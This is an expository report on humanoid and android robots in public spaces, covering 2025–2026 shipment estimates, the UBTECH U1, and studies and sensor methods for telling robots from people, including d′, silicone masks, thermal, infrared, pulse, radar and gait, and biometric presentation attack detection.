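# Humanlike robots in public: telling them from people, preventing fleet-wide failures, and testing them before deployment

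## What humanlike robots are and where the public meets them

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, with a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs. Most humanoids on sale today look like machines up close, with visible joints and a hard shell. An android is a humanoid designed to look like a real person, with artificial skin, hair and facial movement. In June 2026 the Chinese manufacturer UBTECH launched the U1, an android for consumers. Chinese factories were already making machine-looking humanoids by the thousand. Both kinds are moving into places such as streets, shops and restaurants, where people may meet them without having chosen to.

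A robot can resemble a person in body plan, movement, appearance or voice, and it can have one of these without the others. Body plan is the arrangement of head, trunk and limbs. Movement covers gait, gesture and timing. Appearance covers skin, hair, face and clothing, and voice includes both the sound of the speech and the ability to hold a conversation. ROBOTERA (2026), a Chinese maker, sells a humanoid that has part of the human body plan but rolls on wheels instead of walking. Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* reports that a humanoid recently ran a half-marathon faster than any human ever has. Spectators would still not have mistaken it for a human runner. The U1 comes close to a person in skin and speech, but its cheaper versions cannot walk.

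The distinction determines which concerns apply to which robots. Height, weight and the risk of toppling onto a bystander depend on the body plan, whether or not the robot has a face. The risk of mistaking a robot for a person depends on its appearance, movement and voice together, and for now applies to a small number of androids.

### How a current humanoid works

A humanoid's cameras and laser scanner measure its surroundings. Force sensors detect contact, joint sensors measure the angle of each limb, and an inertial sensor in the trunk measures tilt. Electric drives move the joints. Heute's *China baut Roboter im 15-Minuten-Takt* lists drives, joint modules, force sensors and laser scanners as the most expensive parts. Makers therefore want to build more robots, because these parts become cheaper as production grows.

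A learned controller turns what the robot senses into movement. It is software that developers train on data instead of writing rule by rule. A common type, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs movements. Developers have begun to combine it with a world model, which predicts how a scene will change over the next steps of a task. A learned controller contains no written rule for what the robot does when a child steps in front of it. That behaviour comes from the training data, and developers find out what the robot will do by testing it.

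Balance needs a faster loop. A person standing still makes constant small corrections at the ankles and hips without noticing, and a two-legged robot does the same with its motors, many times a second. Engineers call this dynamic stability. The robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting, so it falls when the power goes. A wide wheeled base avoids most of this problem. Batteries also limit how long a robot can run. 严 (2026), in *最高卖99万，续航仅4小时？*, cites the research firm TrendForce's estimate that mainstream humanoids run for two to four hours, most of them on less than two kilowatt-hours.

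Most of these robots also have a network link. They can use it to send their maker data on joint wear, battery state and accuracy, to call on larger models that run on servers, and to receive over-the-air updates, which are new software the maker sends out after sale. All the robots that share a maker's or operator's software, servers or keys form a fleet, even if they are in different places. A careful maker uses a staged rollout, sending an update first to a small part of the fleet and then to the rest only if nothing goes wrong.

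A person at a distance can also use the link to control the robot, wholly or in part, which is called teleoperation. ROBOTERA demonstrated it for the entire body of its L7 humanoid in January 2026. Operators use it to take over when the software fails and to record examples from which the controller later learns. How often they step in during ordinary work is poorly documented, and published shipment figures do not include this information. UBTECH's 2025 sales figure for full-size "embodied intelligent" humanoids, as given in Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*, covers only units over 160 centimetres that are neither toys nor remote-controlled. This exclusion hints that some humanoids on the market run by remote control. A customer facing a humanoid in a shop usually cannot tell whether software or a distant employee is controlling it.

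### How many there are

According to Biometric Update, makers shipped about 17,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, 85 percent of them from China. Output has since grown steeply. At a briefing on 19 October 2026, Wei Wei, an official of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, said China had produced more than 40,000 units by the end of June and forecast more than 100,000 for the year (高, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*).

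Analysts agree that shipments of humanlike robots are growing but disagree widely about how many were shipped in the first half of 2026. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives the lowest count, from Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives the highest, from a Chinese industry group. The counts in between come from the research firm Counterpoint (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*), its competitor IDC (TechNode, 2026, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*), and a Chinese alliance of robot users and makers (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*).

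| Counted by | Shipped worldwide, January–June 2026 | Of these, from China | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | over 97% | WAM |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | no figure | 杨 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 19,000 (77.9%) | TechNode |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | no figure | over 30,000 | ChinaTechNews |
| Chinese industry group | about 41,000 (worked out from the share) | over 40,000 (97%) | 廖 |

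The figure of 40,000 for six months is hard to reconcile with the figures for individual companies. Counterpoint credits AgiBot with about 9,700 units, Unitree with over 7,000, Galbot with over 1,100, UBTECH with roughly 1,000 and Leju with 650, or about 19,500 in total. The remaining Chinese makers would have had to ship another 20,000, as much as more than thirty companies the size of Leju. This is possible, since China has over 140 humanoid makers. But the ministry's phrase, "by the end of June", could also mean a running total since production began, which fits better with the makers' own milestones. Heute reports that Unitree had built around 11,000 two-legged robots by early June and that AgiBot had reached its 15,000th delivery by the end of that month. Global Times nevertheless treats the 40,000 as first-half output, and the industry group explicitly calls it first-half shipments.

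Some of the spread comes from what each analyst counts. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and sold 5,215, according to its listing prospectus, which 廖 quotes. The consultancy Omdia, cited in Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), puts Unitree's shipments that year at 4,200 and the world total at about 13,000. Forecasts differ for the same reason. Counterpoint expects over 50,000 shipments worldwide in 2026 and Smart Analytics Global around 60,000, while the ministry's figure is 100,000 produced in China alone. The ministry's figure is best read as an upper figure for production, not as a count of robots at work.

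Few figures are available for other countries. Omdia's estimates for the American makers Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla are between 150 and 500 units each in 2025. For the first half of 2026, IDC's count includes about 5,500 robots from outside China, while Smart Analytics Global's includes fewer than 600. A gap this large suggests that the two firms define humanoid robots differently.

### Where they work

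Counterpoint sorts the shipments of early 2026 by use. Entertainment, research, education and the collection of training data together accounted for more than 60 percent, guiding visitors and helping customers in shops for about 19 percent, manufacturing for 13 percent and logistics for 5 percent. Applied to 22,000 robots, these shares give around 4,000 for guiding and shop work, about as many as for factories and warehouses combined. More than that meet the public, because many entertainment robots perform in front of crowds, but Counterpoint's published figures do not separate them from laboratory machines. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial applications" above 70 percent, which may be consistent with Counterpoint's figures if "commercial" includes shows and shops. Neither firm counts how many robots are still running months after delivery, and Heute notes that hardly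 any documentation exists on how long they last in daily use.

Traffic duty is the most visible public job for humanlike robots. Hangzhou, a city in eastern China, has 15 robot traffic police on its streets, according to Biometric Update. The number is small, but the setting is demanding because people on a public road have not agreed to deal with a robot, and a traffic officer's gestures carry authority. Human officers also use eye contact and small body movements to settle who goes where. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* points out that mobile robots in public areas currently can't use these signals. The article covers delivery robots and automated wheelchairs. With a humanoid, the problem is harder because a head and two arms make people more likely to expect the missing signals.

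Shops are the larger area of use. Galbot works with the delivery company Meituan on automated pharmacies and is installing retail kiosks across China. Counterpoint describes such places as important training grounds for the robots' software, so a visit to the pharmacy can also yield training data. The carmaker XPENG plans to use humanoids as sales assistants in its showrooms from early 2027.

The evidence from restaurants and catering is mostly of trials. 高 reports that a Chinese government programme is testing and deploying robots in more than 300 kinds of setting, including catering, retail and household services, but does not say how many robots work in each. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* gives a showier example, an AgiBot humanoid demonstrating the tea ceremony at a theme park in Zhuhai. AgiBot's smaller models are also often rented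 for events, so one robot may appear before a different crowd in a different building every few days.

Care is the least developed of these uses. UBTECH lists elder care and psychological support among the U1's purposes, but this doesn't show that the robot is already being used for them. According to Heute, private homes are even harder for robots because floors vary, objects move around, and children and pets get in the way.

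### The UBTECH U1

UBTECH launched the U1 in Shenzhen on 30 June 2026. *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (Chang, 2026) describes a male version 183 centimetres tall and a female version 168 centimetres tall, both with silicone skin, at prices from 119,800 yuan (about 17,650 US dollars) to 990,000 yuan. The skin reproduces pores and fingerprints, and the robot keeps its surface at 37 °C so that it feels warm. UBTECH (2026) claims that the lips follow the speech to within 20 milliseconds and that the software recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90 percent accuracy.

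The three versions differ most in movement. 鍾, in *99萬機器人「伴侶」續航撐不過一晚？*, reports that the Lite is only an upper body, the Pro has all its limbs but cannot walk, and only the Ultra, which costs 880,000 yuan or more, walks by itself. Motors drive 24 of the Pro's 88 joints, and someone has to pose the other 64, which are passive. UBTECH claims that the U1 replicates up to 90 percent of fundamental human movements, but according to 鍾, that figure for the Pro refers to static postures such as sitting, lying and leaning. The Free Press Journal's *This Newly Launched Humanoid Robot Doubles Up As A Personal Companion* says the U1 robots walk on flat indoor floors, without distinguishing between versions. 鍾's account is more credible for the Pro because it gives specifications for each model and draws on the company's website.

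Reporters who watched the launch found the robots only partly humanlike. 顾 (2026), in *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人 原来只卖“情绪价值”，连“仿生”都差点意思*, judged the speech fluent but the face stiff, and quoted a live-stream viewer who thought the robot looked like a person from a distance but was plainly a robot on closer inspection. 廖 (2026), in *售價465萬！陸AI伴侶「續航力撐不過一晚」*, noted a mechanical gait and a gap between the real robots and the publicity images. These are impressions from video, and nobody was trying to deceive the viewers, but they are consistent with the idea that robots' voices are now more humanlike than their faces and gaits.

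UBTECH markets the U1 as a companion and sells it only to adults. It has told reporters that the robot is not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner. The company also plans to donate 100 customised units in 2026 to people it considers vulnerable, including children growing up apart from their parents. These units are meant to copy the face and voice of a designated person, so each would resemble someone its owner knows, not just a human in general.

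Some of a conversation with the U1 very probably passes through an outside server. Chang reports that the robot's emotional software runs on a chip inside it and that user data stays there. But UBTECH describes the robot as having "minimal cloud dependency", and it also advertises reasoning by models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which need several times the memory such a chip can address.

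UBTECH reported 13,361 orders by launch day and wants capacity for at least 50,000 units in 2027. Buyers placed orders with a deposit of 3,000 yuan, so the order count is a weak guide to how many robots will reach homes. On 28 September 2026 the company said deliveries had begun, but customer service at its online shop told 杨 that none had gone out yet (*独家|仿生机器人交付延期？*, 2026).

Humanlike robots in public places raise three problems. The first is recognition, or whether people and other machines can tell that they are facing a robot. This problem is greatest with androids and humanlike voices. The remedies are disclosure, which is anything that lets people nearby know the machine is a robot, and identity codes, which are unique numbers that link each robot to a record of its maker, model and history. The second is coordinated malfunction, in which many robots fail together because their failures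 share a cause, because a fault or attack spreads between them, or because they react to one another. The term does not imply intention. Engineers call a failure with a single shared source, such as a faulty update, a common-cause failure. Any networked fleet has this problem, humanlike or not, but it is worse in a fleet of heavy machines that fall when they lose power. The third is evidence before deployment, or what a developer should have to test and show before such a robot works among people who never agreed to take part in the trial.

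## Whether people can tell a humanlike robot from a person

Most humanoids are easy to recognise up close, but they are harder to recognise when they have artificial skin, wear clothes that cover their machinery, or are far away. Chen and Xu (2026) judge in *RoboFake* that most robot faces are still clearly not human, though researchers are working on each part that makes a face believable, such as skin, lip motion and the timing of expressions. Skin and eyes matter mainly for androids, while gait and timing matter for any humanoid, because a coat and a hat can hide a machine's surface without changing how it walks.

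### What viewers go by

A viewer can judge whether they are looking at a robot or a person by the skin, the eyes, the timing of small movements, the gait, the voice, and the reaction to unexpected events. Fine skin texture is visible only from nearby and in good light, while gait is visible from across a street. The voice helps only if the robot speaks, and the reaction helps only if something unexpected happens while the viewer is watching.

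From a distance or at a glance, people see less detail and are likely to assume that a humanlike robot is a person, because nearly every upright figure on a pavement is one. Dim light should have the same effect, but none of the studies below compared lighting conditions. People in a queue or at a crossing may also miss a robot because they are not normally checking whether those around them are human.

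### Counting both kinds of error

A viewer can take a robot for a person or a person for a robot, and a good test counts both mistakes. The hit rate is the share of robots that viewers call robots. The false-alarm rate is the share of people that they call robots. Psychologists combine the two in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. If viewers say "robot" for 80 percent of robots and 10 percent of people, their d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. Viewers who cannot tell robots from people say "robot" equally often for both, so their d′ is 0 no matter how often they say it.

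The measure d′ separates the ability to see a difference from the readiness to suspect one. A warning that robots are present may lead these viewers to identify 95 percent of them. But if their ability to see a difference hasn't improved, they will also mistake about 32 percent of people for robots, and d′ will stay at 2.1.

Percent correct hides this and also depends on how common robots are. If 10 of every 1,000 passers-by are robots, a viewer who never suspects anyone is right 99 percent of the time but finds no robots. The viewer with a d′ of 2.1 finds 8 of the 10 but also mistakes 99 of the 990 people for robots, and so is right only about 90 percent of the time. When robots are this rare, even this fairly good viewer would be wrong in more than nine of ten accusations.

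### Androids seen for a few seconds

Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, has built androids that copy particular people. Scientific American's *Android Science* describes one of his tests with Repliee, a copy of a Japanese newscaster. An experimenter pulled back a curtain for two seconds, and participants had to name the colour of a cloth behind it. They did not know that the android was also sitting behind the curtain. Seventy percent realised they had seen a robot when it kept still, but only 30 percent did when it made the small movements that people make without thinking.

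The cloth task discourages people from looking for a robot, which makes the test more like ordinary life than most. But the article doesn't report the number of participants or the false-alarm rate. If 30 percent of viewers would also have taken a real woman behind the curtain for a robot, then d′ for the moving android was 0. If only 5 percent would have, d′ was about 1.1. The result supports the claim that movement helps an android pass as human, but it doesn't measure how well people can tell an android from a person.

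In *Composition and Evaluation of the Humanlike Motions of an Android* (2006), Noma, Saiwaki and colleagues showed each participant a still android, a moving android or a seated person for one or two seconds and asked whether it was human. At both viewing times, participants called the real person human most often, the moving android less often and the still one least often. At two seconds, they judged the moving android significantly more humanlike than the still one. The researchers then compared eye, eyelid, neck and chest movements in pairs and found that eyelid movement did the most to make the android seem human.

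People who expect a robot can doubt that a real person is human when they see the person's face for only five seconds. David Silvera-Tawil and Michael Garbutt seated an android called Actroid F next to a person in the same outfit and gave participants five seconds to pick out the human. They then repeated the test with two humans. *How to distinguish lifelike robots from humans* (2015) reports that about half the participants said they could not tell which of the two was the robot. The article gives no score for the android trials, so d′ cannot be calculated.

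The closest thing to a field test took place in 2009 in Linz, Austria, where an android copy of Ishiguro sat in a museum café. Researchers observed its unscripted encounters and reported that almost half of the people they studied mistook it for a human. According to Ars Electronica's *Geminoid Research Collaboration*, the festival had announced the android as a special attraction, which should have made it easier to recognise, but a person was operating it remotely, which should have made its behaviour more convincing. It was also sitting down, so nobody saw it walk.

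Ishiguro told Scientific American that people might confuse a humanlike robot with a person for two seconds or ten, but not for a whole day.

### What silicone masks show about artificial skin

Androids are rare and expensive, so most of what psychologists know about artificial skin comes from masks. Makers of film props produce silicone masks that cover the whole head. *Hyper-realistic face masks* (Sanders, Ueda and colleagues, 2017) describes criminal cases in which police pursued suspects of the wrong age or race because the offender had worn one of these masks. It also describes airline passengers who boarded international flights wearing masks that no one noticed.

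In an early live study, participants saw a mask wearer from 5 or 10 metres away and answered from memory. Very few had noticed the mask. A later experiment, *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, made the task easier by letting participants compare a traveller with a passport photo from 2 metres away for as long as they liked. Only 13 percent mentioned a mask unprompted, and 11 percent of the rest did so after a prompt, so about 23 percent in all noticed before being asked directly. When asked directly, 10 percent still said the traveller was not wearing a mask. 8 percent accepted the masked face as matching a photo of somebody else.

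The figure jumps from 23 percent to 90 percent partly because people pay more attention and partly because a direct question encourages them to say yes. Some would probably say yes about a bare face too. The unprompted 13 percent better indicates what happens at a shop counter, where nobody asks.

Social pressure may also keep people quiet, since it is awkward to tell a stranger that his face looks fake. In *More human than human*, Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2019) removed that pressure by asking participants to choose between photographs of a mask and a real face. The 120 participants who had half a second to look were wrong 33 percent of the time, and another 120 with unlimited time were wrong 20 percent of the time. In a forced choice, d′ is roughly the square root of two times the z-score of the share correct, which gives about 0.6 for the short view and 1.2 for the unlimited one. Both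 groups did worse with faces of another race than with faces of their own.

Some people are much better than others at spotting hyper-realistic masks. *Individual differences in hyper-realistic mask detection* identifies an area just under the eyes as a likely source of the difference and suggests that training might help. In the passport task, however, participants who said the traveller wore a mask gave a wide range of reasons, so there may be no single sign that a public notice could describe.

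These studies show that silicone can pass for skin at 2 metres, even when the viewer has plenty of time to look. They do not show that a robot would pass, because the mask was worn by a living person with real eyes, who blinked, turned his head and responded normally. A robot has to produce all of that with motors and software. The mask results are best read as a measure of skin alone, and they suggest that once makers get the skin right, movement and behaviour will give a robot away.

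### Timing, speech and hidden operators

When a person repeats a gesture, the delay before it varies slightly each time, whereas a simple program keeps it the same. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes experiments by Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues that isolate this cue. Participants sat opposite a humanoid that pointed or looked at something on a screen. It moved after a fixed delay in some trials, and in others after a delay set by a person pressing a key, either live in another room or in an earlier recording. Participants had to say which trials used human timing. In 2022, Ciardo and colleagues, from the same group, extended this work with a humanoid called iCub. According to Inverse, people and the robot pressed buttons together in a game of matching shapes and colours, so that the researchers could test how variation in the robot's behaviour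 affected how human it seemed.

Everyone in these experiments knew that they were facing a robot and had to judge whether a person or a program was controlling it. The same was true in *AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025), where 34 participants asked a robot for information and took a package from it. They could not tell better than chance whether software or a human operator was in control. This weakens the public's ability to identify a robot by how it reacts to something unexpected. A sensible reaction does not prove that a figure is a person, because a human operator may be controlling a robot, and a clumsy reaction does not prove that software is in control.

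Speech is still a stronger clue, at least when software produces it. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgements of spoken dialogues involving nine speech systems and 28 people, and none of the systems passed for human. Newer systems may do better. A teleoperated android can also speak with its operator's own voice, so people are talking with a human through an artificial body.

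### Movement without a face

In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how humanlike robots seem when judged by body movement alone. They gathered video of 11 humanoid robot models, mostly from public robot shows and competitions in 2025, and of people performing the same 15 kinds of action. Software redrew every figure as the same plain body, without face, clothes or metal. Thirty raters watched 1,000 five-second clips in random order, half human and half robot, and scored each from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from human). Nearly half of the robot clips came from simulations, where robots move more smoothly than real ones do.

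| Action | People | Real robots | Simulated robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 1.97 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 | 2.41 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| Standing | 3.80 | 1.97 | no figure |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | no figure |

Real robots scored lowest in fast actions and came closer to people in walking and dancing. A pedestrian is far more likely to see a robot walk than jump, so movement is least useful as a cue where the public would most need it. People's own movements also got less than full marks, scoring below 4 in seven of the ten actions for which the paper compares them with real robots. This may be partly because the plain body model hides a little of the detail in everyone's movement.

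*Towards Motion Turing Test* concludes that raters could easily tell robots from people. But the scores are averages, so the gap of 1.31 points for walking could mean almost perfect separation or considerable overlap, depending on how much the scores for single clips vary. The raters did not always agree. Even after the researchers dropped the five who differed most from the others, a rater's ranking of the clips correlated with the group's at only 0.55 on average, where 1 would mean the same order. The supplement adds that all thirty raters were students and researchers aged 20 to 30, and that fitting a robot's limbs to a human body model introduces small errors.

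The researchers also asked some of their volunteers to imitate robots, and the scores for these clips partly overlapped with those for real robots. In some pairs of dance clips, the person and the robot scored nearly the same. A person therefore has a fair chance of passing for a robot if a costume makes them look like one.

### When viewers refused to believe in a robot

Zhu (2025) reports that many people online insisted XPENG's humanoid robot, IRON, was a woman in a suit. The robot had walked down the stage like a fashion model when the company presented it in Guangzhou on 5 November 2025. The next morning XPENG's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, published a video of the robot's insides, including the lattice structures that serve as its muscles and the microphones in its head. That evening the company switched the robot on in front of an audience, and staff cut open the covering of its leg.

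Accounts differ on the date of the cut. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* places it in the middle of the 5 November presentation, while New Atlas' *Insanely lifelike robot cut open to prove it's not a human* (2025) and Zhu place it 24 hours after the launch. The later date is more plausible because the rumours had to spread before XPENG could answer them, and Gordon (2025) also describes the cut as a reply to talk on social media. According to Dao Insights, even after the cut some sceptics claimed that the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg.

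IRON had no face, as Reid (2025) notes in *Xpeng IRON robot cut open in front of everyone*, so its build and gait were enough to cause the confusion. Live Science attributes the gait to a flexible spine, jointed limbs and artificial muscles. After their main test, Li, Liu and colleagues also had people score IRON's movement, which averaged 4.36, above the 3.92 that people received for walking. IRON was the only machine in their work that scored like a person, though the comparison is loose because the IRON footage was not part of the shuffled set and shows a single robot model.

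Nobody counted how many viewers of the launch were fooled. A small, vocal share of an audience can make a topic trend on social media, and a person in a costume is a reasonable guess at a product show. In terms of d′, the viewers who were fooled missed a robot, but unusually, they did so because they didn't accept its mechanical appearance as proof. Once robots move this well and people can dress up as robots, a mechanical look is no longer enough to tell whether something is a robot or a person.

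### How well people do today

People can very probably tell every humanoid robot now on sale from a person if they see it close up, in good light and for a few seconds. That includes the UBTECH U1, whose face and gait looked stiff to reporters even on video. This judgement is based on the robots' appearance and reporters' impressions, as no experiment has measured how often people get it right.

At a glance, people do much worse. Between a third and two thirds of viewers in the curtain test failed to recognize a seated android as a robot, depending on whether it moved, and roughly half failed in the café. Those androids are more than fifteen years old, so the figures are better evidence about human attention than about the best androids engineers can build. The safest reading is that an android sitting still at a reception desk or behind a window can pass for a person for a few seconds if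 people have no reason to suspect it, but becomes less convincing once they come closer or start a conversation.

Clothed humanoids at a distance are the least certain case. *I-Robot* (2026), a paper on software that classifies movement, assumes that ordinary clothing often makes a humanoid visually indistinguishable from a person. That is plausible for surveillance video, where faces are small and blurred, but the paper did not test it with human viewers. The lower scores for robot walking suggest that people could still recognize most models by their gait, though they might not recognize a robot that moves like IRON.

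How well people can tell a humanlike robot from a person on a street is mostly guesswork, because the curtain and café tests used seated androids, the mask tests used living people, and the movement test used redrawn figures on a screen. The movement test also included no children or older people, who may be the most easily misled. Cities such as Hangzhou already have humanoids on public roads, and researchers could ask passers-by there what they thought they had seen, at measured distances, by day and at dusk. They would have to ask the same question about human officers in the same uniform, because calculating d′ requires knowing how often people mistake a human for a robot.

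## How sensors tell a robot from a person

People nearby judge a humanlike robot by sight and hearing, but sensors can also measure body heat, pulse, breathing and the water in skin. A humanoid with a bare metal shell differs from a person in nearly all of these. An android with warm silicone skin differs in fewer, and a coat and gloves hide some of the differences on any humanoid. Engineers have studied these signals mostly for other purposes, such as keeping industrial robots from hitting workers, monitoring patients, or stopping impostors in masks. No one seems to have published an error rate for using any of these signals to tell an android from a person.

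### Surface heat

Warm surfaces give off infrared radiation, which a thermal sensor converts into a temperature reading. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) describes a system for workplaces that people share with robots. Each of its three cheap sensors has an 8-by-8 grid of detectors and a noise level of about 0.08 °C. The software subtracts the temperatures of the empty scene, leaving the warmth a body adds.

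With so little noise, the coarse grid of detectors limits the range. If the sensor covers an angle of 60 degrees, each detector averages over a patch about 30 centimetres wide at 2 metres and 70 centimetres wide at 5 metres, so at 5 metres a face blends into the wall behind it. A thermal camera with more pixels works from further away, but a thick coat still hides most of the body's warmth, and on a hot day a sunlit wall can be as warm as skin.

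*Robot Detection System 1* (2024) recommends thermal imaging for telling living things from non-living ones, but concedes that it may not be accurate enough. The method works for humanoids that look like machines, because their motors and batteries heat up in use, so they are likely to have warm joints and a cool head. It does not work for heated androids, which can imitate the human pattern better. The UBTECH U1 keeps its skin at 37 °C, and Chen and Xu mention a collection of test images for which researchers warmed mannequin heads to fool thermal sensors. A face at an even 37 °C might still look odd on a good thermal camera, because that is the temperature inside the body and facial skin is usually a few degrees cooler, but a maker could fix this by adjusting the heating.

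### Water in the skin

Short-wave infrared light has a somewhat longer wavelength than visible light. Water absorbs it strongly near 1,430 nanometres, and living skin contains a lot of water. *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) shows the effect in images of a real face and a paper mask at several wavelengths. At 1,450 nanometres, the skin looks dark but the mask stays bright. Silicone also contains almost no water, so it should stay bright too.

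A detector can use this to sort an image pixel by pixel into skin and other material. *An Extensive Review on Spectral Imaging in Biometric Systems* (2018) describes a system by Steiner and colleagues that did this before trying to recognise the face, and detected people wearing 3D masks and other disguises. This signal looks the hardest of those here for today's androids to imitate, because it depends on what the skin is made of, and heating or texturing silicone adds no water.

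The method needs a special camera, because ordinary camera chips do not respond to these wavelengths. It usually needs its own lamp as well, because water vapour in the air absorbs most sunlight near 1,400 nanometres. It therefore suits a gate better than a street. It also works only on bare skin, so gloves, a scarf or thick make-up can defeat it. Moist gel on an android's face might also defeat it.

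### Pulse and breathing

Each heartbeat sends a little more blood into the skin, changing its colour too slightly for people to see. A camera can detect this change by averaging the colour of the cheeks or forehead and looking for a regular rhythm, a technique called remote photoplethysmography. In *A Robust Remote Photoplethysmography Method*, Protopopov (2025) writes that movement, light levels and make-up distort the reading, and criticises earlier methods because their developers tested them on people who kept still in constant light.

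Live tests are still small. *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Real-Time Remote Photoplethysmography (rPPG) Acquisition System* (2025) compared live camera readings with a fingertip sensor in only five sessions, all with the same resting participant. On recorded videos, the system's accuracy dropped when people moved their heads or when the video was heavily compressed and the lighting uncontrolled. Street camera footage usually involves all of these conditions. The method also needs to record several heartbeats, and a pedestrian walks about 14 metres in ten seconds.

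Heart-rate accuracy is also the wrong measure of how well a program tells robots from people. Many of these programs report the strongest rhythm they find within the range of a human pulse, and a flickering lamp can produce such a rhythm on a silicone face. A robot detector has to detect whether there is any pulse, so its developers would need to test it on faces that have none. Chen and Xu hypothesize that signs of life such as blood flow will separate robots from people more reliably than signs of image editing, but they have not tested pulse detection on a robot.

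Radar can detect both heartbeat and breathing, even through clothing. It sends out radio waves and measures how the reflection shifts as the chest moves. The shift in the wave's phase is

Δφ = 4πd / λ

where d is the distance the chest moves and λ is the wavelength. At 60 gigahertz the wavelength is 5 millimetres. A heartbeat that moves the chest by 0.3 millimetres then shifts the phase by about 43 degrees, which is easy to measure. Breathing moves the chest by several millimetres and shifts the phase much more.

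Robots already carry such sensors. *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2017 Team Description Paper* (2017) describes a home robot that a student team fitted with a sensor to measure body motion, heart rate and breathing. It reports that the sensor also worked through walls, so the robot could monitor someone in the bathroom from outside. The paper covers a demonstration and gives no error rate. *ActiveVital* (2026) presents a system that monitors vital signs from a home healthcare robot.

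Walking disrupts radar measurements of a heartbeat because a pedestrian's chest travels about 1.4 metres in a second, nearly 5,000 times as far as a heartbeat moves it. A radar that works through walls may also pick up the breathing of someone behind the robot. Androids can imitate breathing too, and the one that Noma and colleagues tested already moved its chest. A robot is less likely to imitate a heartbeat by accident, but a designer could add a small motor to produce one.

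### Movement and radio emissions

A camera can record gait from further away than it can record any of the signals above. Software reduces each figure to a moving skeleton and classifies the motion. *I-Robot* does this with a network that processes body positions and, in parallel, their changes from frame to frame. Its developers assembled recordings of people and 38 humanoid models performing the same 11 kinds of action, and the network did better on these data than standard motion classifiers. Li and colleagues, who had people rate redrawn figures for human-likeness, also trained a small network to predict the ratings. It did better than several large general-purpose AI models, which performed poorly.

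Gait is harder to measure when a long coat hides the knees or a crowd hides the legs. A motion classifier trained on today's robots may also fail on new models with a smoother gait, such as XPENG's IRON. Teleoperation makes the result harder to interpret because some of the movement comes from a human operator. A limp or an artificial leg can make a person's walk differ from the human examples in the training data.

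Radio emissions are the weakest of these signals. A robot with a network link transmits over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, and its motor electronics produce electrical noise. But most people carry a phone that transmits too, and a robot can run offline. Motor noise fades within a short distance, and electric bicycles and scooters on a busy street produce similar noise. A simple receiver can show that something nearby is transmitting, but not which of several figures it is. There seems to be no published test of this method on humanoids. A code that a robot sends on purpose to identify itself is more useful, provided that the code is accurate.

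### How biometric gates reject masks and replicas

Border gates, banking apps and phones that recognise faces have a similar problem, because someone can hold up a photo or wear a mask to pass as another person. Engineers call this a presentation attack, and they call the software and sensors that catch it presentation attack detection. Detection has to cover solid objects as well as pictures because, as Jia reports, a 3D-printed head has unlocked Android phones and a 3D mask has unlocked an iPhone X.

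The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers this kind of detection, and its third part sets out how to test and report it. It uses two error rates:

APCER = attacks that the system accepts as real / all attacks

BPCER = real people that the system rejects / all real people

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER stands for bona fide presentation classification error rate. If the attacks are robots, the hit rate is 1 − APCER and the false-alarm rate is the BPCER. As with human viewers, a stricter threshold lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER.

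Results also depend heavily on the test material. *Multispectral Biometrics System Framework* (2020) reports how well an ordinary colour camera caught several types of attack. The system made almost no errors when the training and test images came from the same collection. When it was tested on images from a different collection, with the threshold set so that 5 percent of attacks got through, it rejected 87.5 percent of real faces in the printed-photo test, 11.7 percent in the plastic-mask test and 14.2 percent in the facial-prosthesis test. A low error rate from a maker's own laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how a gate will perform elsewhere.

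Chen and Xu came closest to a test on an android. They ran three publicly available detection models on videos of a physical robot face that moves its lips in time with speech. They set each threshold so that the model rejected 5 percent of the faces in a standard set of human videos. They then processed human videos in the same way as the robot clips to make the comparison fair. The table gives their results for compressed images.

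| Detection model | Real faces wrongly rejected (BPCER) | Robot accepted in 39 edited clips (APCER) | Robot accepted in one direct recording (APCER) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniFASNet | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| AENet | 4.9% | 1.8% | 100% |
| MN3 | 5.5% | 81.7% | 100% |

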